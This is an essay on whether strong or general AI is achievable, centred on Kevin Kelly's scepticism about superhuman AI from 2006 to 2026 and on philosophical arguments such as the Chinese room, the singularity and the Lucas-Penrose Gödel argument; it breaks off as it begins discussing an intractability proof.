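# Whether strong AI is achievable, Kevin Kelly's doubts, and why experts disagree

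## What strong AI means and what is in dispute

Strong AI means a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's. Some researchers think nobody will ever build one. Others expect one within a few years, and a few say one already exists. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, is one of the doubters. Since 2006 he has argued that people who expect machines to surpass humans at more or less everything have very little evidence.

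Part of the trouble is that "strong AI" has two meanings. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the philosophical claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind, and that the program explains how human minds work. He contrasted this with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, to which he had no objection. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead described strong AI as machine intelligence with "the full range of human intelligence". Its opposite was "narrow" AI, which he described, in a passage reproduced by the futurist Mike Treder, as matching or beating people at specific tasks such as landing aeroplanes or diagnosing heart disease.

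Kelly and his opponents disagree about strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, which is a machine able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Searle's sense of the term should carry his name, because the two are easy to confuse and the most famous argument against strong AI is about Searle's sense.

### The Chinese room

Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and receives sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back, based only on their shapes. With practice he gets so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued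 that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, leave the room and do everything in his head, and still not know what the characters meant.

Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning in two premises. If strong AI in Searle's sense is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives understanding to any system that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI in his sense is false. Because a "program for Chinese" is defined as one that converses fluently, the argument assumes this ability from the start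 and does not show whether a machine could do the work of a translator or a physicist. Nor did Searle mean to show that no machine can think, since he considered brains to be machines that think.

Kurzweil did not think the two senses could be separated in this way. The encyclopedia reports his 2002 view that a system that displayed the capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. That may be right, but it is a further claim about minds, and an employer deciding whether to use a machine for a job doesn't need to settle it.

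### AGI, superhuman AI and the intelligence explosion

Strong AI, in the sense of ability, is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI differ widely in how much they require. In a World Economic Forum podcast from early 2026, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety there, gave the working definition of the Forum's council on AGI as a system that can perform tasks calling for human-like cognitive function in a range of digital settings. The same podcast included a conversation from the 2026 Davos meeting between Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. According to the moderator, Hassabis had forecast a year earlier a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Amodei had forecast a model that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields, which is far more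 than the council's definition requires.

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition requires this breadth because even a pocket calculator exceeds humans at arithmetic. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, notes that the concept has been familiar in the field since at least Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The paper adopts the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" AI for systems that surpass humans in some applications and fall far below them in others. Schneider uses the term to challenge the common assumption that AI must progress linearly from narrow competence to human level and then to superintelligence.

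The classic argument for expecting machine intelligence to keep rising past the human level comes from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

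The argument is questionable, though, because it works only if thinking is most of what it takes to build the next machine and the gains from each round do not shrink too quickly. Amodei expects something like Good's loop, with models that write code and do AI research helping to produce their successors, but even he conceded at Davos that AI cannot speed up every part of it. Somebody still has to manufacture the chips, and training a model takes time. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress.

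The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our old models of the future stop working. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The first, which he called weak superhumanity, is a mind like ours that runs much faster. The second is a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone would produce it, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to a single human insight.

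Vinge also mixes up the two senses of strong AI. He wrote that if Searle's critique, or that of the physicist Roger Penrose, was valid, the Singularity might never come, because people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware. This does not follow from Searle's critique. A program whose answers match those of a first-rate chip designer can help to design chips, whether or not it understands them. Searle's argument therefore threatens Vinge's hope for computers that are "awake", but not the prospect of runaway improvement in machines.

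### Large language models and scaling

Large language models, or LLMs, set off the current debate. An LLM is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start of training these numbers are random. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this process over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems in mathematics and programming where software can check the result and reward success. This later training turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions, reasons at length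 and operates other software. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in 2020 that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as each of these grows, so developers could estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. The curve describes only prediction error, and much of the dispute over LLMs is about whether they will gain every human ability as that error falls.

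### Four questions in one

"Is strong AI achievable?" contains at least four questions. Is it possible in principle, for any machine or for a digital computer in particular? Could anyone muster the computation, energy and time it would require? Could present methods, meaning LLMs and their close relatives, reach it if scaled up? And is it near?

Whether strong AI is possible in principle, whether present methods can produce it, and when it might arrive are separate questions. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland is physically possible, for example, but nobody is going to pay for one. If strong AI is impossible in principle, the other two questions no longer matter, but knowing that it is possible would barely help us predict when to expect it. Even if present methods fail, strong AI may not be distant, since somebody may find a better method next year.

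In 1992 the Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, but they disagreed widely about how much computing power the brain has. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case, Vinge reckoned, those computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of up to ten million, and the computing power required would determine the cost of building such a machine.

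### Where the main positions part

Penrose is the best known of those who think strong AI is impossible. In a 2002 article he concluded that the Chinese room refutes strong AI in Searle's sense. He has also argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove, that computation cannot account for consciousness. Of these two arguments, only the one from Gödel might limit what machines can do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith address machines' abilities directly in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system of a kind that no mathematics can model well enough for a computer to match that intelligence.

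In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that cognition may well be a form of computation. Unlike believers in strong AI, they deny that anyone can produce a human-level system by training on data with realistic resources. They argue that the problem is intractable in the technical sense, meaning that the computation it needs grows explosively with the size of the task.

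Kelly's best-known objection comes before any of the four questions, because it makes little sense to ask how far away a target is if the target is badly defined. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) similarly argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a contest between an AI and an isolated individual is a poor measure of anything.

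Unlike Penrose, another group thinks strong AI is possible, but it does not expect LLMs to get there. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a 2022 position paper that scaling would not be enough. He proposed a design based on a world model, which is a system's internal representation of how physical things behave in space and time. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for combining neural networks with systems that explicitly manipulate symbols.

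Amodei and Hassabis hold that strong AI is near. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said his forecast of 2026 or 2027 would not be far off, and Hassabis kept to even odds by the end of the decade. Both lead companies that have a great deal to gain if people believe them. They agree less than they seem to, because Hassabis thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, above all the ability to come up with a new question or hypothesis rather than solve a problem someone else has posed. His view of present methods is therefore partway towards LeCun's, though his timeline is much closer to Amodei's.

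Some say AGI already exists. The novelist Robin Sloan made this claim early, in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026). Sloan based it on the word "general", because earlier landmark systems each served a particular purpose, while language models turned out to serve a vast range of purposes. The next month, in an invited comment in *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) contend that current LLMs qualify by reasonable standards. They compare LLMs with individual humans, who are neither perfect nor competent at everything. In the University of California's account of the comment, Erika Johnson quotes Chen's complaint that people often conflate general intelligence with superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between Chen and Amodei is therefore about definitions.

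The comment also revived Searle's question. On the day it appeared, the philosophy news site Daily Nous ran an item about it, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In the discussion below the item, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right outputs without any intelligence. That is a fair objection to calling such a system intelligent, but it doesn't challenge the claim that the system can do the work.

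### Which evidence bears on which question

A claim that strong AI is impossible in principle rests on philosophical or mathematical argument, so testing it means looking for a faulty step in that argument. A working strong AI would also refute the claim. Lesser evidence, such as a record exam score or a chatbot's mistake on a simple sum, neither refutes the claim nor proves it.

The cost of strong AI depends on how much computation a brain performs, what hardware costs, and how quickly the computation needed grows as problems get harder, all of which have to be estimated. In 2005, Kurzweil put the functional equivalent of a human brain at 10 quadrillion calculations a second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. Even if he was exactly right, the controversy then moves to the algorithms, as he said himself, and hardware prices can't settle it.

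The useful evidence on whether present methods can lead to strong AI comes from controlled experiments. Researchers take an ability that LLMs supposedly lack and vary the task until they can tell whether the ability is missing or something else went wrong. Judging how near strong AI is requires trend lines and the track record of people who have drawn them before. Kelly's complaint about definitions is also partly empirical. If scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together, a single number captures something real about intelligence, and "smarter" has a real meaning. Psychologists have more than a century of data on this for humans, and researchers can now run the same analysis on machines. The evidence on an intelligence explosion lies in the history and practice of research, particularly in how much of a discovery is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish.

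## Kevin Kelly's case against superhuman AI, 2006 to 2026

Kevin Kelly is a technology writer, not an AI researcher. He helped launch *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until January 1999, according to the biographical note to *The Technium* (2014), published on the website Edge. *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (Toohey, 2026) describes that book, *Out of Control*, as a sprawling study of hive minds and other systems that organise themselves from the bottom up. Kelly uses the word "technium" to mean all of human technology acting together, according to Noahpinion's interview *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*. It is also the name of his blog.

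Kelly's case rests on analogies, on other people's findings, and on asking believers in superhuman AI for their evidence, rather than on experiments of his own.

Kelly accepts that AI will transform the world and may improve itself, but he denies that the result will be one general mind that outdoes us at everything. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) found it hard to imagine anything that would change the world as much as cheap, powerful, ubiquitous AI that learns and improves itself. He expected it to disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electrification did. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2014), he predicted that self-enhancing AIs would proliferate and would augment human intelligence rather than replace it.

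### Why the singularity always looks near

Kelly's first attack, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, appeared on his blog in 2006. It targeted Ray Kurzweil, who had estimated when computers would overtake brains by comparing the processing power of neurons and transistors. Kelly gave the resulting date for the singularity as about 2040, but Kurzweil has said 2045 since 2005, as Mediafax's Romanian report *„Profetul” singularității* notes. Kurzweil also published many charts of exponential growth, which Kelly thought created an illusion.

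Kelly argued that the singularity "is always near" because an exponential curve seems to turn vertical at whatever date it is drawn. Suppose some measure of progress doubles every year. After 20 years it has grown about a millionfold. On a chart drawn in year 20, with the latest point at the top of the page, year 19 is halfway up and year 10 is at a thousandth of the height, which looks like zero. The curve seems to stay flat for years and then turn vertical around year 20. On a chart drawn in year 30, year 20 is at a thousandth of the height, and the vertical part has moved to year 30. Kelly concluded that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same alarming chart in 1800.

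He was right about exponentials. 2^t is finite in every year, and no point on its curve is special. But other kinds of growth do reach infinity on a fixed date. The simplest example is 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. The table sets T at 30 years and multiplies the function by 30 so that both curves start at 1.

| Year t | 2^t | 30/(30 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.5 |
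| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3 |
| 29 | 536,870,912 | 30 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | infinite |

The exponential is ahead until the last second before year 30. It doubles every year, while the other curve takes 15 years to double, then 7.5, then 3.75, and so on, so it fits infinitely many doublings into 30 years. It reaches infinity at year 30 however the chart is drawn.

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" is a more awkward case than Kelly allowed. It plots how long ago each major event in history happened against how long the world then waited for the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The straight line means roughly that the waits shrink in proportion to the time left before the present. That is growth of the 1/(T − t) kind, not exponential growth, as Kelly called it. But Kurzweil counted every date back from the day he drew the chart, so T is simply that day. If Franklin had counted back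 from 1800 instead, events from millions of years ago would hardly have moved, and he would have added more recent events of his own. Kelly's conclusion therefore still holds for this chart.

The objection is much weaker against Kurzweil's forecast, which did not depend on a curve going vertical. An exponential passes any fixed threshold on a definite date, however it is charted. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes one million just before year 20. Kurzweil may have misjudged how much computation a brain does, or what that much computation would achieve, but neither mistake would come from how the curve is drawn.

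Kelly's objection about curves also doesn't apply to Good and Vinge's feedback argument, which rests on a mechanism rather than a chart. If each generation of machines designed the next in half the time, the doublings would speed up just as they do in the table's last column. Physical limits would stop the process short of infinity, but machines could far surpass us first. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 essay from Telling the Future, argues from the same mechanism, citing as evidence that AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build AI.

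### Three types of mind

Kelly did have an answer to Good and Vinge in the same essay, and it is a better argument than the one in the title. A chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, he wrote, but no chimp can build a mind smarter than a chimp. Being intelligent is therefore no guarantee of being able to make something more intelligent. He distinguished three cases:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot build a copy of itself.
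- A Type 2 mind can build a copy of itself but nothing substantially smarter.
- A Type 3 mind can build a smarter mind that can in turn build one smarter still.

Kelly pointed out that nobody has shown that humans are Type 3, though we assume it. We may be Type 1, or greater intelligence may have to evolve slowly.

This exposes a gap in Good's argument that is wider than Kelly described. Even a Type 3 mind, as Kelly defines it, guarantees only two steps up, and a runaway needs every successor to be Type 3 as well. Believers can reply that if humans can build a better designer than themselves, that designer should be able to do what humans did. But the gains may still shrink with each round, and Kelly's taxonomy doesn't establish whether they do. It identifies an assumption believers make without showing that the assumption is false, and in 2006 there was little evidence either way.

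Kelly himself thought his most important point was that people inside a great transition cannot see it. He saw language as a singularity of sorts, but one in which the cavemen who acquired it noticed nothing unusual. He therefore expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new took shape. This is in tension with his scepticism, because if a transition feels ordinary from the inside, the ordinariness of life today is no evidence that we aren't in one.

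Kelly reposted the essay on Substack in early 2026, and a reader called Michael objected that the singularity was never really about rates of growth. He said it was about a phase transition, when the rules of a system change even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. In an unsigned reply, someone who appears to be Kelly "plead[s] guilty" to having conflated the two and agrees that a phase transition could come "any day now". That is a large concession, because most people who worry about the singularity care about the change in the rules, not the shape of the curve.

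Kelly did not give up his original argument, though. In a September 2026 podcast, written up in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), he again said that every point on an exponential looks like the moment before liftoff. He also repeated a comparison from 2006 between the singularity and the Rapture, when Christian believers rise bodily into heaven. He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with "nothing in between".

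### The five assumptions of 2017

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, from April 2017, Kelly took up the question that audiences at his talks asked him most often, which was whether AI would become so much smarter than us that it would take our jobs and drive us extinct. Some experts shared the worry, he wrote, and at a recent conference a panel of nine had all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off. He does not name the conference, though the description fits the one at Asilomar, California, that January. He thought the expectation of a takeover by such an AI rested on five assumptions, and he could find no evidence for any of them:

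1. AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially.
2. We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
3. We can build human intelligence in silicon.
4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Against these he set five "heresies" for which he thought the evidence was better.

Kelly's main argument was that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but we don't call squirrels superhuman. He wrote that AIs will likewise beat us in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". After two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task either.

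If intelligence has many dimensions, ranking minds may well be meaningless when each is better at some things. But a machine that beat humans at every task would be ahead of them on any ranking, so the idea of superhuman AI makes sense without a single scale. Kelly's case therefore depends on his prediction that no such machine will appear, which has a clear meaning and could turn out to be false.

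Kelly also denied that human minds are general-purpose, so he thought them a poor model for a general-purpose machine. He argued that our intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and occupies only a corner of the space of possible minds. Because engineers cannot optimise everything at once, he expected specialised minds to outperform one that does everything. That may be true, but an AI only has to outperform people to be superhuman. A general AI could be worse at chess than a chess program and worse at arithmetic than a calculator, and still be better than us at both.

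Kelly disputed a common argument that a silicon computer could run a human mind. Its proponents rely on the Church-Turing thesis, which Kelly worded as the claim that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time, but no real computer has either. Kelly argued that a very human-like process of thought, running at a useful speed, would need something very like human tissue, and that growing such tissue would cost more than having a baby. This argument applies to machines that imitate human thinking, not to a machine that does the full range of human work in some alien way. Kelly thought alien thinking was AI's chief asset.

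Kelly noted that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asked why intelligence should be any different. He also asked whether humans might already be at the maximum, but offered no evidence that they are. Superhuman AI would only need to be more intelligent than humans, which a finite limit could still allow.

Kelly had better evidence about exponential growth. He had asked AI experts for signs that AI's performance was growing exponentially, and all of them agreed that there was no metric for intelligence and that progress wasn't exponential anyway. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each additional level requires exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly read this as nearly the opposite of an intelligence explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while the output rises one level at a time. Kurzweil thought few levels remained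 and didn't see his reply as a retreat. He said his date of 2029 for human-level AI still looked comfortable.

The last heresy was that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Kelly had been attacking thinkism, the opposite belief, since 2008. He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on living things take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out. He thought AI research also takes data and trial and error. He still expected AI to speed up discovery a good deal, so the dispute is about how much faster it will be.

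Kelly ended by comparing believers in superhuman AI to the cargo cults of Micronesia. Islanders there had seen aircraft drop goods during the Second World War, and decades later some were still waiting for the planes to return. The comparison adds nothing to the argument, because it is fair only if believers have no evidence, and that is what is in dispute.

Kelly was less certain in the essay than its title suggests. He wrote that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he thought it very low. He put superhuman AI in the same class as an asteroid strike, a risk that deserves some precautions but shouldn't dictate policy on everything else. He supported work on making AI friendly, and he expected AI to "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the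 century through hundreds of new species of mind, none with general intelligence.

### After the language models

Large language models challenged this position because a single model could write essays, translate, and program, whereas Kelly had predicted specialised minds. He has since written a good deal about these models, and some of his 2017 claims have held up better than others.

Kelly has held most firmly to the idea of many alien minds. *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted the following August, says we should always speak of AIs in the plural and that none will think like a human. He still holds that intelligence "is not a ladder". In October 2026 he posted "Swarm Intelligence", whose opening appears in RSS Parrot's *The Technium* (2026), an automated feed of his blog. In the post he sketches a world fifty years from now in which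 most AI is invisible. He considers this more likely than one huge AI in the sky.

In the memo he also repeated his claim about exponentials in a sharper form. The only exponential in AI, he wrote, is in the input, because a modest improvement in reasoning takes exponentially more data and computation. He concluded that "we have time", and that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already had, even if it never improved again. As in 2017, this argument conflicts with Kelly's own statement that we have no good measurements of human intelligence and none at all of the extra-human kind. If that is true, he can't know that AI's intelligence is growing slowly, only that nobody has shown that it is growing fast.

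By October 2026 he was relying on an exponential himself. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly (2026) writes that the computation an AI needs for a given capability has roughly halved every eight months, and that with hardware improvements the cost halves every six or seven. Ten years at that rate would reduce the cost by a factor of between about 140,000 and a million. Kelly concludes that individuals will be able to train their own models within about a decade. Internazionale's *Parentesi* (2026), an Italian weekly's summary of the essay, emphasizes the political hope behind it, that a world run by a billion AIs would be better than one run by three or four. Kelly hasn't contradicted the memo outright, because cheaper ability is not the same as greater ability. But large companies can spend the same savings on bigger models, and he writes that making AIs bigger is the most reliable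 known way to make them smarter. His claim that the inputs are the only exponential now needs at least a qualification.

Kelly has narrowed his denial that AI is superhuman. In a February 2026 essay, "Three Modes of Cognition", he divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense and continuous learning. LLMs have knowledge reasoning, which he says already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans". AI has some world sense, which is a grasp of how physical things behave, such as knowing that objects don't vanish when they are out of sight. He says Waymo's cars drive better than people. AI lacks continuous learning, so an agent that someone corrects today makes the same mistake tomorrow. Kelly thinks this is a major reason agents have not replaced workers.

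*Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence* (August 2026) applies the same diagnosis to robots. Kelly writes that today's models have PhD-level knowledge of every subject but flounder when put in a body. The bottleneck is data, since there is no record of physical experience to match the store of digitised text. He is somewhat confident that the gap will last a while. According to RSS Parrot, he made a bet in 2026 with Craig Mod, who felt sure that robots would soon play basketball better than humans.

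This is a different kind of argument from the one he made in 2017, when he said the idea of a machine smarter than humans was meaningless. Now he lists missing parts that somebody might supply. He expects the next sudden jump in ability to come when someone solves continuous learning, and he says nobody knows whether that will take a new kind of model. He also says that the three modes together "can make something like a human intelligence", without mentioning human-like tissue, which comes close to dropping his claim about silicon.

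In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, another of his 2026 posts, Kelly argues that LLMs can reason because people had already put reasoning into their writing. Writing a paragraph takes logic and writing an essay takes sustained thought, so a network that learns the patterns of enough essays also picks up some patterns of thinking. This gives him a reason to doubt that scaling will be enough, because he thinks creative leaps come from repeated cycles of learning, not from knowledge. He suspects that ever larger networks will bring diminishing returns, and notes that the brain runs on 25 watts. But he also recalls that leading computer scientists were sure for decades that neural networks would never do what they now do. He bets that their next leap will come from something equally unexpected.

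Kelly has also become less certain that intelligence has many dimensions. *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025) still calls it "clear" that intelligence has several, and compares it to water, which people took for an element until chemists split it. At Kelly's request, ChatGPT drew up a table of 49 cognitive elements, grouped into families such as perception and reasoning and coloured by how well engineers can reproduce each one. A chatbot's list is no evidence that the elements exist, and Kelly treats it as a prototype. In the same post he predicts that every current theory of intelligence, including his own, will prove "profoundly wrong". On a podcast, Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, he said there might be only one universal intelligence, though he suspected not.

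In August 2026, he published *Without a theory of intelligence*. He writes that we don't know whether intelligence has one dimension or many, how to measure it, or whether today's LLMs are at 1 per cent or 90 per cent of what their hardware allows. If that is right, his first heresy of 2017 was premature. So was his confidence that a singularity is very unlikely, because he now holds that without a theory we can never predict what AI will do.

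Two weeks earlier, Kelly had written a line that is harder to reconcile with anything he wrote in 2017. He recommended a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and mentioned "his correct prediction 40 years [ago] of AGI in 2028", although 2028 had not yet arrived. Kelly made the remark, preserved by RSS Parrot, in passing in a list of links, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered forecast. Still, he probably wouldn't have written it if he thought general intelligence was a myth.

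Kelly's considered view that November was more cautious. In *New Units of Knowledge*, Kelly (2026) writes that AI may not be a "normal technology", a phrase he borrows from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but that it will have limits and costs because it is real. He calls it a magic genie that will attempt any chore we give it. Each genie will be fast at some chores and slow at others, so people will use different genies for different work. He has largely conceded that one machine can attempt nearly everything, and his case now rests on the claim that it will do some of those things badly.

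## Arguments that no machine can be generally intelligent

Kelly has always acknowledged that he could be wrong about superhuman AI. Some philosophers and scientists go much further and claim that mathematics rules out a machine with human-level intelligence, or at least any realistic way of making one. But they have to explain what is wrong with a simple counterargument, which starts from the fact that the human brain is a physical object and is already generally intelligent.

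### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out this argument in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI within centuries, unless something like a war or a ban stops us from using the capacity. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

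Chalmers says the brain, like every other organ, is a machine in the sense that it is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He thinks we can emulate it because computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. By definition, an emulation would behave roughly as a person does, and he considers such behaviour enough for AI.

The point about microphysics supports only one of the two claims in the premise about our capacity to emulate a brain. It suggests that somebody with unlimited computing power could emulate one. It doesn't show that anybody will have enough computing power within centuries, which depends on how much of the brain's detail matters and how much computing power it would take to simulate. Kelly made much the same complaint in 2017. But the first claim is enough to argue that strong AI is possible at all.

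Philosophers have attacked every premise. J. R. Lucas denied that the human mind is a machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could emulate human thinking. John Searle, in his Chinese room argument, and Ned Block denied that an emulation would have a mind. In reply to Searle and Block, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

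Chalmers answers Dreyfus and Penrose by arguing that AI need not be a conventional computer program. As Chalmers reads him, Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, but allowed that it might work like a neural network. Since engineers now build AI with neural networks, that objection no longer applies. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too.

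The remaining objection is that something nonphysical affects the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. That opponent is disputing how hard the task is while accepting that a physical process has done it once.

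### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Lucas based his argument that the mind is not a machine on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check every proof. Gödel showed how to write, in any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts the formula. So a consistent system, meaning one that never proves both a statement and its negation, cannot prove the formula. The formula is therefore true, because it states that it is unprovable in the system.

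Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied this to machines in four steps:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. So for any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

If the Lucas-Penrose argument works, nobody can, even in principle, build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

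The argument fails at the claim that we can see that the formula is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. But a second theorem of Gödel's shows that the machine cannot prove its own consistency. A person therefore does better than the machine only if they can establish that it is consistent. That may be easy for a small system in a logic textbook, but a program that matched a human mind would be vast, and nobody could check it by inspection. Excellent logicians have missed contradictions even in short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

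Penrose's version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in summary, tries to close this gap by having each of us consider our own reasoning. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning powers. I know that I am sound, meaning I never reason my way to a falsehood, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. F′ should be able to prove whatever I can work out from the assumption that I am F, but it cannot prove this formula. From this contradiction, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning.

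A contradiction shows that one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Penrose gives up the assumption that F captures my reasoning, but it is much easier to give up the assumption that I know I am sound. Mathematicians publish mistaken proofs, and other experts sometimes believe them for years. Penrose could reply that mathematicians eventually correct their mistakes, but believing that they always will is different from knowing it. If our reasoning were a consistent formal system, Gödel's second theorem would lead us to expect that we could not prove its consistency.

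Machines can make mistakes too. Lucas's argument covers only consistent machines, and reliable parts do not make a machine consistent in his sense. A computer can execute every instruction correctly and still print sentences that are false or contradict each other, as language models often do. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent set of rules can prove, but not what a fallible machine can correctly guess. People and machines may therefore both be able to get a great deal of mathematics right without being able to certify that they always will.

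Most logicians who have examined the argument reject it. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, argues, as Gödel did, that the theorems alone do not rule out that the mind is a machine. He also claims to prove that the arithmetic Lucas would need is inconsistent. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, from the same journal, calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse". It also notes that Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's speculation that the brain acts as a quantum computer is a completely separate issue. That speculation could be true even though the argument from Gödel fails, but it would need evidence from physics and neuroscience.

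Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would matter little for strong AI in the sense of ability. He identified one kind of formula that a given machine cannot prove, but people don't need to prove such formulas to do their jobs. Nearly all published mathematics follows from a single standard set of axioms, which a computer can apply as well as a person can. Finding interesting proofs among all the possible ones is very hard, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

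### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concede that a human-like machine is possible in principle, which Lucas denied. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that training on data cannot produce one in practice.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are encoded as strings of 0s and 1s, and n, the maximum length of a situation's string, measures how complex situations can get. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a human might.

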